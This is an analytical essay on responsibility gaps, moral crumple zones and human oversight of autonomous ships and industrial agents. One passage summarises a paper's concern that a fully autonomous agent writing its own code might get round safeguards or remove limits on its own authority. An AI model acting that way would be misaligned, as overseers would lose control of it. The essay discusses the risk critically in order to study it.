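Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes an accident, there can be nobody who deserves the blame. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's maker normally passes control to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. If it behaves as specified, the operator answers for the results; otherwise, the maker does. But a machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so the maker can no longer predict it and the operator can't rely on the specification.

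One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The algorithm may still be good at reducing the average wait. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this one isn't necessarily a sign of bad programming.

Matthias also rejects the remedy of having a person check every decision. Another of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced specialist. If a specialist were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the software. The same is true of a ship whose owner wants it to cross an ocean without an officer on watch.

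The responsibility gap is real, but narrower than this suggests. Somebody still decides to release a machine that learns in service, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Matthias accepts that a maker might answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from blame for the particular delay. For a company deciding whether to install the lift, the maker's responsibility for the warning may matter more.

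Many industrial agents also stop learning before deployment. The model at Yokkaichi stayed the same, so engineers could test the same model that would control the valves. They still couldn't predict everything it would do, but responsibility rarely requires that. A ferry company can't predict which crossing will have an engine failure, but it is still responsible for how well it maintains the engines.

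Answering for an accident can mean taking the blame, explaining what happened, paying for the damage or preventing another one. Matthias's argument is strongest for blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, while some forms of civil liability require only a simple causal connection. A law could therefore make a shipowner pay for a collision even if nobody was at fault.

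Courts tend to reject companies' attempts to pass responsibility to software. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The case was simpler than a collision at sea, where an operator or master could share the blame.

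### When the wrong person takes the blame

After an accident, the more common danger may be that people blame whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. As a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of a technology they may have had little control over.

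One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had cut back the emergency cooling, but they were relying on misleading instruments. Managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The official inquiry described these wider problems, but Elish argues that the story of operator error persisted in news coverage and later popular accounts.

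Elish doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone can be applied too broadly. The second officer on the Royal Majesty told the master he had seen a buoy when he hadn't, and the design of the GPS receiver doesn't excuse that. A fair investigation has to examine what the nearest person could have known and done, and then do the same for the people who chose the equipment, wrote the procedures and set the staffing. Stig Ole Johnsen, a Norwegian safety researcher quoted by Ocean Autonomy, says an investigation should start with human error rather than end there.

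The responsibility gap and the crumple zone can occur in the same accident. If the designer, the company and the software supplier can each plausibly deny control, the operator may be the only person left to blame. Requiring human sign-off can make this worse, because it always records a person as having approved the decision.

### Is one responsible master fair?

The MASS Code's rule of one responsible human master easily passes part of the tracing test, because it makes clear who is responsible. But it can fail the test of balance between responsibility and ability. When the link was lost at night in the earlier example, the master was responsible for a ship they could not see or steer.

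A commentary from UiT calls this a capability gap, in which a person has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. The term is more exact than "responsibility gap", because the law has made somebody responsible but the arrangement may have left that person unable to act.

Macfarlane, interviewed in Ocean Oculus' *Autonomous vessel accountability*, says that responsibility under current maritime law "always comes back to the master". Splash247's opinion article *The master's responsibility* welcomes new technology but argues that people in offices ashore who take away a master's decision-making power must also share the responsibility.

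A good defence of the rule is that clear command prevents confusion. Somebody has to decide whether to slow down, call for a tug or turn back, and the designer, the owner and the operator can't decide that together in five minutes. Splitting control between the officer and the autopilot made matters worse on the Manawanui. A single master also gives other ships and coastguards someone to deal with.

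A single master can also resist pressure from the company. According to UiT, the ship's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority. If the software reports people in the water, the master can abandon the schedule to rescue them without waiting for a manager to approve the cost. Under the Code, a new master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking command.

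The defence is convincing about who should give orders during a voyage, but it doesn't follow that the same person should take all the blame afterwards. The captain of a conventional ship doesn't answer for a hidden crack in the rudder just because they were in command when it broke.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to separate the two. Pilots have a duty to check, before they rely on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers and producers have a duty to make that check possible. On a ship, the master should find out before departure what the software does when the link fails, which boats it tends to miss and how to narrow its authority. The master may be responsible for an accident after ignoring this information, but the company is responsible if it withheld the information or would have punished the master for refusing to sail.

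Macfarlane suggests borrowing the role of accountable manager from aviation, a named person who answers to the regulator wherever an incident happens. This could work well alongside a master, who would answer for decisions during the voyage, while the manager would answer for how the company had equipped and staffed it. If the manager replaced the master instead, the manager would become the new crumple zone, the one person who takes all the blame.

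### The case against giving machines more authority

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give AI agents more control. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which existing functions to use, when and how. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

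Their main concern is that actions that look safe individually may combine to cause harm, and that an agent able to write new code might get around a safeguard its designers thought was secure. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify these risks. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

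The argument against the fifth level is strong for a chemical plant, where an agent that could rewrite the control code might also remove the limits on its own authority. But it applies to fewer systems than the title suggests, because neither software that steers a ship around traffic within fixed limits nor the agent at Yokkaichi is fully autonomous in this sense. The claim that risk rises with autonomy also has exceptions. On Piper Alpha, leaving the fire pumps on automatic would have given a machine more authority and probably made the platform safer. The people who caught the false alarm in 1980 could compare independent evidence, which a supervisor looking at one screen can't do.

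Others would reserve only the most serious decisions for people. Liu and Xu take the strict view that in high-risk operations, AI should only support a human who makes the final decision. Taken literally, this would require a driverless truck to get permission before braking for a pedestrian. Sharma and Pursiainen avoid this problem by sorting decisions by how quickly they must be made as well as by their consequences. They would let software stabilise an electricity grid on its own, but want people to approve restoring service after a failure. In a major crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits, because the choices involve political and ethical trade-offs.

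Li and colleagues argue instead that people or institutions must keep authority over a system's goals and standards, while machines can take over execution and routine checks. On this view, software may decide how to keep a reactor at its set temperature, but only people may decide how much risk to their neighbours is acceptable in return for more output. Where the rules require an accountable person to sign off, as with the release of safety-critical engineering work, that person needs evidence, time and the power to refuse.

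They also offer a way to decide how often someone or something should check a long task against outside information. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, the probability that n steps are all correct is:

P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

If p, the chance that each step is correct, is 95 percent, the chance that every step in a run is correct is slightly above even for 13 steps and slightly below even for 14. If p is 99.9 percent and the owner wants 99 percent confidence, the longest permissible run is ten steps. Li and colleagues would also add a check before any irreversible action, however short the run. These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of p, which the owner has to measure on the task in question.

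These positions are harder to defend when a decision is both urgent and grave. A rule that people must make all high-consequence decisions does not help when a ferry has seconds to turn. People can still decide in advance what the ferry should protect and what risks it may take, which is closer to what Li and colleagues have in mind.

### The case against relying on oversight

Li and colleagues cite a 2022 article on government algorithms by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy. Green argued that people often can't oversee algorithms in the way that policies expect. A requirement for human oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable, and it lets the agencies and companies behind the system avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

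The argument also applies well to industry. A regulator might reject a ship because its collision-avoidance software misses too many small boats, then accept it once the owner adds a remote operator with an approval button. If the operator sees only what the software sees, the ship is as dangerous as before, but it is now certified and the operator can be blamed for a collision.

Supporters of oversight can rightly reply that removing the requirement wouldn't fix the software either, and that some owners would use the change as an excuse to employ fewer people. But these are reasons to demand better oversight. An owner who counts an operator as a safeguard should have to show how many of the software's mistakes the operator catches, just as they would have to show that a shut-off valve closes reliably.

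### The case for giving machines more authority

The strongest argument for delegation is that if a machine would cause fewer deaths than the people it replaces, choosing to keep those people in charge results in some deaths that the machine would have prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because they resemble the accidents that have always happened.

According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the US Department of Defense wanted commanders to exercise human judgement over autonomous weapons, while guidance from the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a driverless vehicle needed a human driver. The difference makes some sense, because weapons are meant to cause harm, whereas better driving software might prevent crashes that already kill people.

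Human approval can also make a good machine worse. Suppose a share e of the machine's decisions are wrong. A supervisor catches a wrong decision with probability c, but spoils a right one with probability r, by rejecting it or answering too late. With approval, the share of wrong outcomes becomes:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose a supervisor catches 60 percent of a machine's wrong decisions but changes 0.2 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, requiring the supervisor's approval halves the error rate to about 1 percent. If the machine is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, approval more than doubles the error rate, to 0.24 percent. At these rates, the supervisor reduces errors only if the machine makes more than about one mistake in 300 decisions.

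Experiments suggest that this mathematical result matters in practice. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. They also mention the Off-Switch Game, a theoretical result in which a robot does best to let a person switch it off if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person judges correctly. The case for deferring to people is weaker when they judge badly.

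The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which favours the machine in some cases. If a supervisor wrongly rejects a plan to restart a plant, the company loses a day's production, but wrongly approving it may kill people. Requiring a supervisor's approval can therefore be worthwhile even if it produces more mistakes in total. It is much harder to justify for braking, where a late answer can kill someone.

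The argument also depends on knowing that the machine is safer, and when disasters are rare, it takes a very long time without an accident to show that. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that nobody has proved the human alternative safe to the same standard. An owner should compare the two under the same conditions, not a tired crew with a machine in favorable conditions.

Even a fair comparison of total deaths can leave out who bears the risk. Suppose moving a crew ashore prevents four deaths among seafarers over some period, but the software's mistakes cause two more deaths on fishing boats. Total deaths fall by two, but the people on the fishing boats might still object, since they face a new danger and get none of the benefit. Their objection doesn't settle whether the software should have this authority, but it is a good reason for a regulator to hear from them before granting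 it.

Some people think it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to autonomous weapons. Applied to industry without qualification, this objection would rule out even relief valves and automatic brakes. It is stronger when an action knowingly sacrifices someone, such as flooding a burning engine room with carbon dioxide while a crew member may still be inside. Even if a machine could estimate the odds better than the ship's master, the dead crew member's family could reasonably expect an explanation from a person who had made the decision or had decided beforehand exactly when the machine should make it.
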